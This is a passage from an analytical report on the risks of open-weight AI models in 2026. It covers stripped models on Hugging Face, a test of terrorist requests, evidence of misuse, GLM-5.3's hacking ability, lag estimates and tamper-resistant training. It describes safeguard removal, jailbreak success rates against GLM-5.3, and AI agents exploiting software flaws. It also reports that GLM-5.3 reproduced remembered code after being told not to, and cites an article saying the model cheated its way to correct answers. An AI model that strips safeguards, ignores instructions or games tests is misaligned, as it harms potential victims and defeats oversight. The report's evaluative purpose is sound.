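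*The Open-Weight Paradox* concludes that restricting open-weight models misses the main problem, because fine-tuning can weaken safeguards wherever a developer allows it. The paper is right about this weakness but omits what a provider can do about it. A provider can screen the customer's examples before training, add examples of refusals, and test or retrain the finished model. Toh and Jain note that it can also detect an attack and revoke access, as with any hosted model. All of these measures can fail, and Hossain and colleagues cite research in which harmful training examples got past a provider's checks. But because the customer never receives the weights, the provider can delete the only copy of a modified model if it discovers one.

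### What small actors still cannot do cheaply

Removing a model's refusals adds no ability, so a model too weak to find a flaw in a well-defended computer system will still be too weak afterward. Teaching it to find one would take good examples of that kind of work, which few people can produce, and probably much more training. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) describes a top tier of attackers with expertise, private data and computing resources comparable to a developer's own, but a small actor has none of these.

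A small actor can work around the problem by giving the model relevant documents along with the request, which can make up for missing facts but does less for missing skill. The actor can also wait for a company to publish a more capable model, which costs nothing and provides far more ability than a few hundred dollars of fine-tuning could.

The largest models are also expensive to run. At 4 bits per weight, Kimi K3's weights alone fill the memory of 18 graphics processors with 80 gigabytes each, and fine-tuning would take more. If each processor rented for $3 an hour, the 18 would cost about $1,300 a day, or $39,000 a month. A small actor could afford to run the model for an afternoon, but not continuously for months or on enough machines to handle thousands of requests at once.

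Tse and colleagues conclude that the risk from the largest open-weight models lies mainly with well-resourced attackers. Some of these researchers work for Z.ai, a Chinese company that publishes such models and benefits from that conclusion. The arithmetic on the cost of running a model supports them. The cost of removing safeguards is less reassuring, because only one capable team has to remove them. As Tse and colleagues acknowledge, that team can then publish the result for everyone else to download.

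The protection these costs provide depends on what an attacker wants to do. Writing fraudulent emails takes only a small model on a laptop, but an attacker who wants the most capable open-weight model to search for software flaws around the clock has to buy a room full of processors or rent them from a company that keeps customer account and payment details on file.

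## Models with safeguards removed on Hugging Face

Most people who want a model without refusals can download one that someone else has already modified and posted on Hugging Face, a website where anyone with an account can publish or download a model. Each model has a page with its files, the uploader's description and a count of recent downloads. According to *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (Huang, 2026), more than 18 million people use the site to share over 3 million models. Jensen Huang runs the chip maker Nvidia, which agreed in September 2026 to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion. He promised that the site would keep hosting open-weight models from every developer. Nvidia sells many of the processors that run those models, so it has a commercial interest in keeping them easy to get.

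### How many there are

Hugging Face hosts thousands of stripped models, meaning models whose refusal training somebody has deliberately removed. Recent counts range from about 6,000 to nearly 12,000, largely because the counters looked for different things. The quickest way to count stripped models is to search for the labels that uploaders give them. Casper (2025), in *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, told the audience of a talk that they could try this search on their laptops. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, gives a later count based on labels. NPR, drawing on research by NCITE, a counterterrorism centre supported by the US Department of Homeland Security, gives a figure for models stripped by one popular method.

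Searching by label misses models whose uploaders do not say that they removed the safeguards. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, instead used software that checked each model's page for how the model was made. The software treated it as a sign of missing safeguards if the model was built from one whose safeguards had been removed, or was trained on harmful text. The newest detailed count is *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, by Garcia, May and colleagues (2026) at the security company 10a Labs. They ran a wide set of searches and had an AI model sort the 17,727 results.

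| Source | Listings up to | Count | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | March 2025 | 11,598 | Unguarded models of any kind, including copies |
| Casper | November 2025 | About 7,000 | Search results for two labels |
| Garcia and colleagues | March 2026 | 3,471 originals and 8,164 copies | Stripped models and compressed versions of them |
| NPR | May 2026 | Over 6,000 | Models stripped by one method |
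| Stokel-Walker | July 2026 | Over 6,500 | Models tagged with any of three labels |

Each row of the table measures something different, so the table does not show a trend. Counts from a single source using the same method throughout show clear growth. NPR's figure rose from about 600 in 2024 to about 6,000 in May 2026. Garcia and colleagues found that people published about 89 newly stripped models a month until late 2025, when a program that automates the removal of safeguards came out, and about 338 a month afterwards.

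Most listings are compressed copies, which made up about 70 per cent of the originals and copies that Garcia and colleagues counted and 75 per cent of Lin and colleagues' total. Hugging Face therefore had roughly 3,500 distinct models with safeguards removed by early 2026. Even with copies included, such models made up less than half a per cent of what the site hosted.

Lin and colleagues also counted base models that never had refusal training. The most downloaded model on their list, with almost 20 million downloads, was a Mistral base model that many people use for ordinary work, so its download count is weak evidence of demand for models with safeguards removed. Only 8 per cent of the models on the list had more than 10,000 downloads.

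### One person modifies, thousands download

Lermen and colleagues spent up to $200 and needed some skill to remove Llama 2's refusals. Downloading a model with its safeguards already removed is free and takes about as much skill as installing a game, so a small actor who could never have modified the model gets the same result as the person who did.

Garcia and colleagues found that two fairly separate groups supply these downloads. At least 1,055 accounts had published models that they had stripped of safeguards themselves, and most had published only one. At least 1,011 accounts had compressed stripped models to run on ordinary computers, usually without any visible contact with the people who stripped them. Some of these accounts take requests from the public. One account had stripped 192 models, which other people turned into about 1,800 compressed copies. Models with 3 to 8 billion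 weights, small enough for many laptops, were the most common.

Ease of use seems to matter more than the number of models on offer. Garcia and colleagues also searched GitHub for programs built on stripped models and found 1,643. About 30 new programs appeared each month in mid-2024, and at least 140 a month by late 2025. The rise began in mid-2025, months before the automated program multiplied the supply of models, and coincided with improvements to a popular application that downloads and starts a model with one command. One family of stripped models, available by default in that application, powered 30 per cent of the programs.

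Some users don't need a computer that can run the model, because one company sells access to stripped models on its own servers. For one model, it charges $0.20 per million tokens (pieces of words) that a customer sends. The company paid a well-known maker of stripped models to produce a version of a Mistral model, and volunteers then made 73 copies of that version. A business like this has customer accounts and could watch for misuse, but it attracts customers by promising not to refuse their requests.

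### A test of terrorist requests

Tech Against Terrorism, a London non-profit run by Adam Hadley, works to disrupt terrorist activity online. In July 2026 it published a test of how readily AI models would help someone prepare an attack, summarised in its *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026). The test covered 27 models, 23 of them open-weight. Hadley's team sent almost 2,500 requests, roughly 90 per model, covering 26 kinds of terrorist activity. Each request was a single question in English, and the testers did not try again after a refusal.

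Two of the models were versions with their safeguards removed that anyone could download. One complied with 89 per cent of the requests and the other with all of them.

The ordinary models did not do very well either. Across all 27 models, 57 per cent of responses were full refusals. In another 15 per cent, the model began by refusing and then supplied the content. About a third of responses gave an attacker useful help beyond what a web search would easily find. The two models with safeguards removed account for little of this. If every model received the same number of requests, leaving those two out raises the full-refusal rate only to about 61 per cent.

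The models refused about 80 per cent of requests about explosives but only about a third of those about edged weapons, improvised chemical weapons or obtaining firearms. When testers presented a request as research, compliance rose from 17 to 42 per cent, although the technical content was the same. Removing safeguards therefore makes the most difference on subjects that developers have guarded well. On other subjects, an attacker could often get an answer from a model with its safeguards intact by lying about the purpose.

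Anthropic's Claude, a closed model, and Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi, ranked safest. Two ordinary Mistral models ranked at the bottom alongside the models with their safeguards removed. Tech Against Terrorism concludes that openness did not separate the safe models from the unsafe ones. That is fair for models as their developers released them, but Falcon3's ranking applies only to the unmodified model.

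The compliance figures show whether a model will answer, but its instructions can still be wrong. The test for useful help is stricter, but it compares each model with a web search. An estimate of marginal risk would also have to compare it with the open-weight models an attacker could already download. Two stripped models are also a small sample. Lin and colleagues put 55 harmful questions to each of 84 unguarded models and got an answer 69 per cent of the time, against 23 per cent for 22 ordinary models. They counted any reply without a stock refusal phrase as an answer. Even by that generous measure, a model advertised as unrestricted may still refuse many requests.

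### Evidence of real misuse

Hadley's team wrote its own requests, so its results don't show what criminals and extremists do with models whose safeguards have been removed. Researchers studying that have to rely on what those people advertise, admit or leave behind.

Tech Against Terrorism keeps a list of more than 30 public cases in which AI helped someone plan or carry out terrorism or other mass violence, and links them to more than 70 deaths. The list covers AI tools in general, though, and NPR notes that people have used popular chatbots with their safeguards in place to plan mass violence. The list is therefore not evidence that attackers needed a model with its safeguards removed.

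Evidence that extremists use models stripped of safeguards is thin. NPR reports that someone in a chat room for supporters of Islamic State claimed to have used one to research explosives for an attack on a building in the United States. Nobody seems to have confirmed the claim. Broekaert and Clarke criticise a tendency to assume that violent extremists adopt new technology quickly and skilfully in *The Pandemonium Narrative and Its Limits*. Their caution is reasonable, although using a model that somebody else has already stripped and compressed doesn't take much skill.

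The evidence about crime is better. Lin and colleagues found 32 listings related to unguarded models on three underground forums, mostly for sexual role-play, malicious code and hacking. Experienced members taught newcomers to build cheap substitutes for criminal chatbots sold by subscription. The researchers also used directories of AI tools to find 52 websites running on unguarded models. One sexual role-play service reportedly had more than 14,000 active users, many paying $19.99 a month. Some of the role-play produced by unguarded models involves child abuse. NPR reported that a member of another crime forum asked how to get a model to help with scam calls, and someone recommended a program for removing refusals.

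Garcia and colleagues classed 411 of the 1,643 programs on GitHub, or 25 per cent, as explicitly malicious. The figure is uncertain because an AI model did the sorting and no person checked a sample. The category includes programs for hacking and fraud, as well as some that produce content other models would refuse to produce. Only nine of the 1,643 were dedicated generators of malicious software. A program on GitHub may also have no users.

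Criminals seek out models with their safeguards removed, discuss them and build businesses on them. It is much harder to show that a particular fraud or break-in would have failed without such a model, because a phishing email contains nothing that identifies the model used to write it, and the victim may never learn that a model was involved.

### The clearer case of image models

Image models provide the best-documented parallel. By November 2025, modified open-weight image models had become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). Casper cites the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes such material, as saying that offenders prefer these models because they run offline on the offender's own device, where nobody can moderate or detect the output.

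Sexual images of adults made without their consent are a related problem. In July 2026 the research group AI Forensics reported that seven of nine image-editing tools on Hugging Face produced fake nudes without users having to bypass a safeguard, according to the OECD's *Hugging Face AI Models Used for Generating Non-Consensual Deepfake Nudes* (2026). Regulators in Britain and the European Union have taken an interest.

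Offenders' use of image models shows that people will run a model at home when hosted services refuse them. It is weaker evidence about how much damage a language model without safeguards does. An abusive image is harmful in itself and police can find it on a seized computer, whereas advice on committing a crime harms nobody until someone acts on it successfully, and it may leave no evidence.

### Who has a good reason to use one

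Security work is the most common justification for removing safeguards from models. People who protect computer systems need to read malicious code, reproduce attacks and test their own defences, and a model with safeguards may refuse to help. Hugging Face had this problem in July 2026, when an AI agent system broke into its network. *Be Ready Before the Attack* (Boudier, 2026) describes how the company's security team first tried to analyse the attack with leading closed models, but the providers' safeguards rejected the logs because they contained malicious commands.

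The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai, according to OpenMined's *Hugging Face had to leave the commercial APIs*. Boudier works for Hugging Face, which benefits when companies run open models, but the incident shows a drawback of service-side safeguards. It is weak evidence for the need to remove safeguards from models themselves, because the team used GLM-5.2 as Z.ai had released it and only had to move the work off the providers' servers.

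Fiction and sexual role-play appear to be much more popular than hacking. Based on uploaders' descriptions, Lin and colleagues counted 3,446 models for sexual role-play and 2,369 for sexual storytelling, with some overlap, but only 413 for offensive security work. They call all of these functions malicious, along with medical advice and anatomy, which 390 models offered. That category is too broad, because adults in many countries may legally write erotica, a novelist may want a convincing villain, and someone with an embarrassing medical question may just be tired of being turned away. But the same models also permit role-play about abusing children, and their publishers cannot exclude only the users who want that.

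Researchers who study online abuse need models that can produce it. Kapoor and colleagues mention one such team, which simulated toxic speech. Samuel Hunter of NCITE told NPR that police might use a modified model to simulate possible terrorist attacks. He was also troubled by how cheerfully some models without safeguards encourage a user who proposes violence, which could affect an isolated person even if the technical advice is useless.

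The developer of one popular program for removing refusals says that most demand comes from legitimate research, but he has an interest in saying so, and nobody can check. In *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現*, the Taiwanese journalist 何 (2026) reports that Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, thinks the benefits do not outweigh the risks. Andrew Arditi, whose research underlies a common way of stripping safeguards from models, wants users to be able to customise a model without removing all of them. A security company could then have a model that discusses malicious code but still refuses to help with explosives. That would serve most professional uses, though it would not satisfy people who object to a few companies deciding what a model may discuss.

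### What Hugging Face can do

Hugging Face already has rules that it could apply to some of these models. ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy* records a ban on content designed to damage systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. The company can delete a model or suspend an account. It also lists milder options, including lowering a model's visibility in feeds and rankings, asking the uploader to make it private, and "gating" it so that users must meet some condition before they can download it.

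The company has stepped in only occasionally. In early October 2026 it took down a version of GLM-5.3, Z.ai's newer model, that had been stripped of its safeguards and that its uploader had marketed for cyberattacks. Stokel-Walker found that the same uploader still had other stripped models on the site a month later. One was another version of GLM-5.3, which by the uploader's account refused 7.5 per cent of harmful requests. Hugging Face did not explain why it had removed one and left the rest. A possible reason is that its rules cover models designed for attacks, and a model that answers every request isn't necessarily designed for them. But if Hugging Face judges a model's purpose by its description, an uploader can keep the same weights online by not advertising them for attacks.

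Labels do little to restrict access. Hugging Face's *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3* describes a "Not For All Audiences" tag, meant to spare people violent or sexual content they hadn't asked for. Lin and colleagues found the tag on 16.5 per cent of the models they identified and took it to mean that Hugging Face had flagged them for breaking its rules. But uploaders can add the tag themselves, so the figure doesn't measure how often the company acted. The site also scans files for viruses, according to *Hugging Face*, a guide from Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner. This protects people who download a model but doesn't affect what the model will write.

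Hugging Face could require proof of identity before anyone downloads a model with its safeguards removed. This would put off some casual misusers and give police a name to start from, but it would somewhat reduce everyone else's privacy. It would not stop a verified user from passing the file on. The company could also hide these models from search results. Uploaders would probably invent new labels, but Hugging Face could check its own records with something similar to Lin and colleagues' method, which finds models by their ancestry.

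Hugging Face might achieve more by concentrating on the accounts that compress models. Garcia and colleagues found that just three of them had made 52 per cent of the compressed copies. But some of these accounts convert models of every kind. Stripped models made up only about 6 per cent of the output of one of the three, so closing that account would have taken down thousands of harmless files. Another of the three has since disappeared from Hugging Face, along with its 936 copies of stripped models, but Garcia and colleagues say versions of them still circulate elsewhere.

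### What it cannot reach

Hugging Face cannot remove copies of models from other sites. Lin and colleagues found that a third of the unguarded models they identified on Hugging Face had already spread to five other hosting platforms. Models also move to Hugging Face from other sites. Civitai, a site for sharing image models, deleted at least 50,000 models that imitated real people, and 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reported that users had put thousands of them on Hugging Face. The reappearance of 5,000 models is a serious failure, but it also suggests that most of the 50,000 did not move to the next most obvious host. Deletion by one host can therefore make models harder to find even if it cannot eliminate them.

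A host also cannot delete saved copies, or stop people from removing the safeguards from the original models again on their own computers. Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves, but he saw a difference between that and giving everyone models with the safeguards already removed. Takedowns would mainly affect people who can download a model but would not manage, or bother, to modify one, a group that includes many small actors but not the most dangerous ones.

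## GLM-5.3 and the shrinking delay behind closed models

A small actor who cannot make a model more capable can wait for a company to publish a better one. In 2026, the wait for serious hacking ability was less than five months. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April and gave it only to selected organisations, because it could build attacks on software without human help. By the end of August, anyone could download GLM-5.3, a Chinese model that nearly matched Mythos Preview in one of Anthropic's own tests.

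### The model Anthropic held back

Hacking often starts with a vulnerability, a mistake in a program that lets an outsider do something its makers never intended. The attacker then needs an exploit, code that takes advantage of the mistake, and writing one has long required rare skill. Anthropic had Claude Opus 4.6, its model from February 2026, try to turn known vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser into exploits. It succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits.

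ExploitBench, a benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University, gave similar results. It contains 41 vulnerabilities in a component of Google's Chrome browser, and its top level requires the model to run code of its own choosing on the target. According to Anthropic, Mythos Preview reached that level on 21 of the 41. The only other model to reach it did so on two, with special software built around it.

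Anthropic expected other companies' models to catch up, so it tried to give defenders a head start. Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that the trusted organisations with access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software.

### Z.ai's two-week delay

Z.ai, a Beijing company listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange, published its open-weight model GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. When it announced the next version, GLM-5.3, on 14 August, it said it would hold the weights back for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai had trained the model to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments.

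Z.ai planned to use the delay to run more security checks and strengthen the safeguards. KrASIA reported that only selected partners and verified users would get the most sensitive functions at first. Z.ai then published the weights under a permissive licence, according to the DeepLearning.AI article *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy on AI safety, told the reporters Baptista and Chen that he knew of no Chinese developer that had previously given safety as its public reason for delaying the release of weights.

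Z.ai's safeguards for GLM-5.3 were a real change of practice, though they probably had little effect on attackers. Z.ai told Baptista and Chen that it had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Downloaded copies included the training but not the screening or monitoring systems. On 4 September, about a week after Z.ai released a smaller version, GLM-5.3-Flash, jyn (2026) noted in *we have a year to fix security everywhere* that somebody had already published a copy with its refusals removed. The hardware to run it cost roughly $5,000 to $15,000, which many small actors could afford.

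Before finishing its checks, Z.ai also announced how long the delay would last, which suggests that it was working to a date rather than a release condition. Its warning about the model's power could also be seen as advertising, though KrASIA notes that Z.ai's shares fell 3.6 per cent that day.

### How capable GLM-5.3 is

Fasano and colleagues published their tests on 29 September. GLM-5.3 built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview (Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*). If Mythos Preview also had 410 attempts, the success rates were 12 and 14 per cent, and a difference of six successes could easily be due to chance.

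An attacker can retry after a failure, so a 12 per cent success rate per attempt understates the risk. If each attempt had an independent 12 per cent chance of success, at least one of ten attempts would succeed about 72 per cent of the time. The true figure is probably lower, because some targets will withstand any number of attempts.

Fasano and colleagues also used simple techniques that got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time but failed against Claude. Anthropic, which makes Claude, competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, and gains if customers and governments see open-weight models as dangerous. The comparison also favours Claude because it has service-side safeguards.

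Fasano and colleagues quote a 17 September assessment by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which described GLM-5.3 as the most cyber-capable open-weight model. CAISI had examined the previous version, GLM-5.2, more than two months earlier. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), that model reached 21 per cent of the milestones on ExploitBench, against 38 for Claude Opus 4.8, 41 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 57 for Mythos Preview. CAISI ran GLM-5.2's downloaded weights on its own servers and tested the closed models with their service-side safeguards off, so that refusals would not hide what they could do.

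GLM-5.2 refused most of CAISI's 30 openly malicious requests but never refused in ten tests that required it to build exploits step by step. Its refusal training seems to have made it more sensitive to a request's wording than to the work involved, so a low compliance rate on openly malicious requests alone would have made it look safer than it was.

Japan's AI Safety Institute rated GLM-5.3 more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

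The security company Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on whole attacks rather than single exploits. Its 13 scenarios drew on real incidents, and in each the model had to choose a route through a simulated network, complete several interdependent steps and recover from failures. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the model refused none of the scenarios and completed three at least once. Irregular had not seen a better result from an open-weight model, though AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) adds that GLM-5.3 still trailed the leading models. Counting a scenario as completed after one success is generous, because it shows that the model can carry out the attack but not that an attacker could rely on it.

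Irregular also planted vulnerabilities in public source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In about 80 per cent of the successful runs that Irregular examined, the model had been helped by code it remembered from training. It repeatedly reproduced remembered code even when Irregular told it not to. Axios reported that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 per cent on CyberGym, a benchmark of known vulnerabilities, beating Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Memory could also have inflated that score. But Irregular has seen the same behaviour in closed models, so this doesn't show that GLM-5.3's score was inflated more than Fable 5's.

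### Whether serious harm followed

Nathan Lambert, who has helped build open models, responded to the warnings on 6 October. He wrote that GLM-5.3 had been available for more than a month and that there was "little public evidence that much has changed". He thought that if Mythos Preview had leaked in April, security incidents would have increased but the world would have been "more or less fine". He saw the fear of open-weight models, which had led some people to want them banned, as a prediction, and he expected it to turn out wrong.

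Lambert's argument in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026) weakens the most dramatic forecasts. He quotes the podcast host Rob Wiblin, who said in April that Mythos Preview would be "an actual disaster" in the hands of criminals or hostile states. Anyone who expected that disaster within weeks of a comparable model's release should now think it less likely.

A month without reported incidents is much weaker evidence about harm that is gradual or hard to trace, as misuse of a downloaded model tends to be. Victims may not discover a break-in for months. Suppose, with invented numbers, that GLM-5.3 caused ten extra serious break-ins in its first five weeks, that victims noticed half of them in that time, and that investigators could publicly name the model in a tenth of those. The expected number of publicly attributed cases would be 0.5, so the most likely count would be zero.

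The claim about April has a separate weakness. GLM-5.3 arrived after defenders had spent months using Mythos Preview to find vulnerabilities, including the 10,000 that Anthropic reports. If Mythos Preview had leaked in April, attackers would have had it before any of that work was done. A calm September may therefore mean that the danger was exaggerated or that the head start helped, and Lambert's evidence doesn't show which.

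The situation looked more worrying in the second half of October, when so many critical vulnerabilities came to light that people began to speak of "Black October". Silcock (2026), in *Is this the new cyber normal?*, discusses eight sets of them from about a week. The most prominent was PHP2Shell. *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that a suspected China-linked attacker used AI to help exploit it, took full control of 25 servers and breached a network affiliated with the US government. Another case was already public before Lambert's first post. Paganini (2026), in *AI Agent Chains Zammad Zero-Days To Take Over DIVD Systems in Seconds*, writes that an AI agent used two previously unknown flaws to gain full control of systems within seconds at DIVD, a Dutch organisation that reports security flaws.

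These incidents show that attackers now use AI effectively. They are evidence against open release only if the attackers used open-weight models, and "AI-assisted" could equally describe an attack that used a closed model whose safeguards failed. The surge in reported vulnerabilities is also ambiguous, because some of the reports come from defenders who look for flaws to fix them.

On 30 October Lambert wrote that he largely stood by his view but was "nervous about it". He conceded that "fine" was perhaps the wrong word for an expensive and difficult period in which the software industry would have to change how it works. He had seen technology companies working hard to keep people secure, but he still distinguished that from public infrastructure going down, which he had not seen.

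### How to measure the lag

Evaluators measure the lag by giving the same tests to open-weight and closed models, finding a closed model that the best open-weight one matches, and counting the months between their releases. Estimates from 2026 range from three to seven months.

The best-documented figure comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which in July estimated a lag of four to seven months in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The two ends of that range come mainly from different tests of GLM-5.2, so it is not a margin of error. One test was a set of 70 short tasks, some suitable for a technically minded beginner and others for an expert with more than ten years' experience. On these, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6, which was four months older. The other test was a simulated attack on a company network, where GLM-5.2 got only as far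 as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older.

AISI's internal tests of open-weight models from January to September 2025 found a lag of six to ten months behind closed models. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that in October 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on cybersecurity. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives estimates for general ability, calculated on 3 December, which put Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind.

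| Source | Open-weight model | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Short cyber tasks | 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Attacks on simulated networks | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | About 4 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Overall | About 6 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Overall | 3 months |
| Raschka | Ergo | Overall | 6 months |

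Much of the disagreement arises because the evaluators measured different things. The clearest example is CAISI, which tested one model and found it two months further behind overall than in hacking. A company can shorten the lag in a particular skill by training for it, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3, and a general index may miss the change.

Easy tests also hide differences. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.8 both scored 91 per cent on a benchmark of graduate-level science questions, which would suggest that GLM-5.2 had no lag. On an unpublished test in which models had to rewrite programs in another language, GLM-5.2 scored 42 per cent and Opus 4.8 scored 61. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on the unpublished test. Z.ai has an obvious interest in a favourable comparison, but journalists can be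 generous too. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) described GLM-5.2 as rivalling Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 in agentic work, meaning tasks that a model carries out over many steps.

The measured lag also depends on which dates are compared. Going by Anthropic's exploit test, GLM-5.3 was announced just over four months after Mythos Preview, and Z.ai published the weights two weeks later. But the public couldn't use Mythos Preview in April, so the lag would be shorter if measured from when ordinary customers first had that ability. It would be longer if open-weight models were compared with the models leading companies were running internally.

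A new release can also quickly change the measured delay behind closed models. In July, AISI and CAISI jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 on a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours to attack (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). Kimi K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, while the best closed models averaged 28.5. GLM-5.2, released a month earlier, had reached step 11. Kimi K3 finished the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, though the network had no active defenders.

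For an organisation that needs to protect its computers, AISI's and Epoch AI's cyber estimates are more useful than Raschka's overall figure. They support a lag of roughly four to seven months, shorter than in 2025, but they don't show that the lag kept shrinking during 2026. On 8 December, AISI judged in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that the gap had "broadly held" since July.

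### Why a constant lag releases more ability

A steady lag may sound reassuring, but open-weight models have to improve as fast as closed ones to keep it steady. The independent evaluator METR measures progress by the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), it reported that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months on its largely software tasks. The best public models managed up to 27 hours. If open-weight models follow the same path L months later, the length they can manage is

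27 × 2^(−L/3.6) hours

This gives about 12.5 hours with a lag of four months and about 8.5 hours with a lag of six. The table continues the same trend for a year.

| | Best closed model | Open-weight, 4-month lag | Open-weight, 6-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 27 hours | 12.5 hours | 8.5 hours |
| In 6 months | 86 hours | 40 hours | 27 hours |
| In 12 months | 272 hours | 126 hours | 86 hours |

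The open-weight models are equally far behind in every row, yet after a year people can download a model that handles tasks ten times as long. The trend may not last that long, and skill at software tasks isn't the same as skill at hacking. But even if the trend slows, as long as closed models improve and the lag holds, each new open-weight model makes something possible that the previous one did not.

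The formula also shows that a shorter lag need not mean that open-weight models are closer in ability. If task length doubled every seven months in 2025 and open-weight models were eight months behind, closed models would have handled tasks about 2.2 times as long as open-weight models could. With a doubling time of 3.6 months and a lag of five and a half months, they would handle tasks about 2.9 times as long. Open-weight models would have fallen further behind in ability, yet defenders would have two and a half months less warning.

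Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, about five months after Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5, one of the two Anthropic models to which the United States had restricted access. AISI found that Kimi K3.1 Pro performed about as well as Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks with stronger security, although neither model completed AISI's hardest network.

### Time to prepare

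AISI describes the lag as time for defenders to prepare, by using the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers get similar ability without the safeguards. The benefit depends on how quickly fixes reach the computers that need them. Somebody has to find a flaw, the software's maker has to write and test a fix, and every user has to install it. If the lag is four months and a hospital takes six months to update a machine, the machine is exposed for two months even though the fix exists.

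Publishing a security fix can alert attackers to the flaw, and Firefox's developers publish fixes in its source code before ordinary users receive the update. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Lee (2026) found in a controlled test that GLM-5.3 could turn such fixes into working exploits for six Firefox releases, at a cost of about $1,000 each. Firefox has more than 200 million users, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Lambert points out that an attacker would still need to get the exploit to a victim. But a developer who once had weeks to deliver an update may now have only days, and no delay by Anthropic or Z.ai would change that once a capable model is public.

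Defenders also don't all get the same time to prepare. Large software companies may have early access to a restricted model, while a small company or a town council has to wait for their fixes. For defenders without that access, an open-weight model can be the first one available that is capable enough to check their own systems. Fasano and colleagues acknowledge that GLM-5.3 can help defenders as well as attackers, and Lambert thinks that open models help to keep the two sides in balance. Open-weight models can also be cheaper, for attackers as well as defenders. AISI estimated that a full run on its simulated company network cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with Opus 4.6.

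An article in Lawfare argues that governments cannot keep dangerous models away from criminals and should put more effort into securing government and private computer systems. That is good advice for the long run, since the delay always ends, but delay still helps because securing those systems takes time. Defenders had 129 days between the announcements of Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3. Z.ai's two weeks added about a tenth to that, which was enough to fix some flaws that its partners found but probably too little for most users to install the fixes.

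## Deep Ignorance and training that resists modification

Z.ai's two-week delay gave defenders some time, but the GLM-5.3 it then released had the same hacking skills as the version it had held back. A developer could instead release a model that was never trained on the dangerous material. If the developer removed texts about biological weapons before training, a user who stripped out the refusals would get a model that answered questions about such weapons but had very little information on them. The user would then have to train it on the subject.

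Researchers call this data filtering. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) calls it "currently the safeguard hardest to strip out after release". That ranking is weak evidence that filtering is durable, because the Financial Times removed another safeguard, refusal training, in less than ten minutes.

### Hardening a finished model

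Earlier researchers mostly tried to protect models that had already learned the material. In 2022 Peter Henderson and colleagues proposed "self-destructing models", which would adapt poorly to harmful tasks but still adapt well to useful ones. In 2024 a group led by Rishub Tamirisa published a tamper-resistant training method, which is meant to increase the number of training steps an attacker needs to restore a removed ability. (A step is one adjustment of the weights after the model has read a batch of text.) In both methods, the developer simulates somebody fine-tuning the model for a harmful purpose, then adjusts the weights so that this fine-tuning makes less progress.

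Other defences change how the model responds to a subject. Unlearning often trains it to react to dangerous text with something close to noise, and circuit breaking diverts its internal activity when the subject comes up. An attacker then has to do enough training to restore the original response. None of this can make recovery impossible. As *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models* points out, somebody with enough computing power could train a new model from scratch.

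In later tests, other researchers defeated several of these defences with modest amounts of fine-tuning.

### How Deep Ignorance filtered its data

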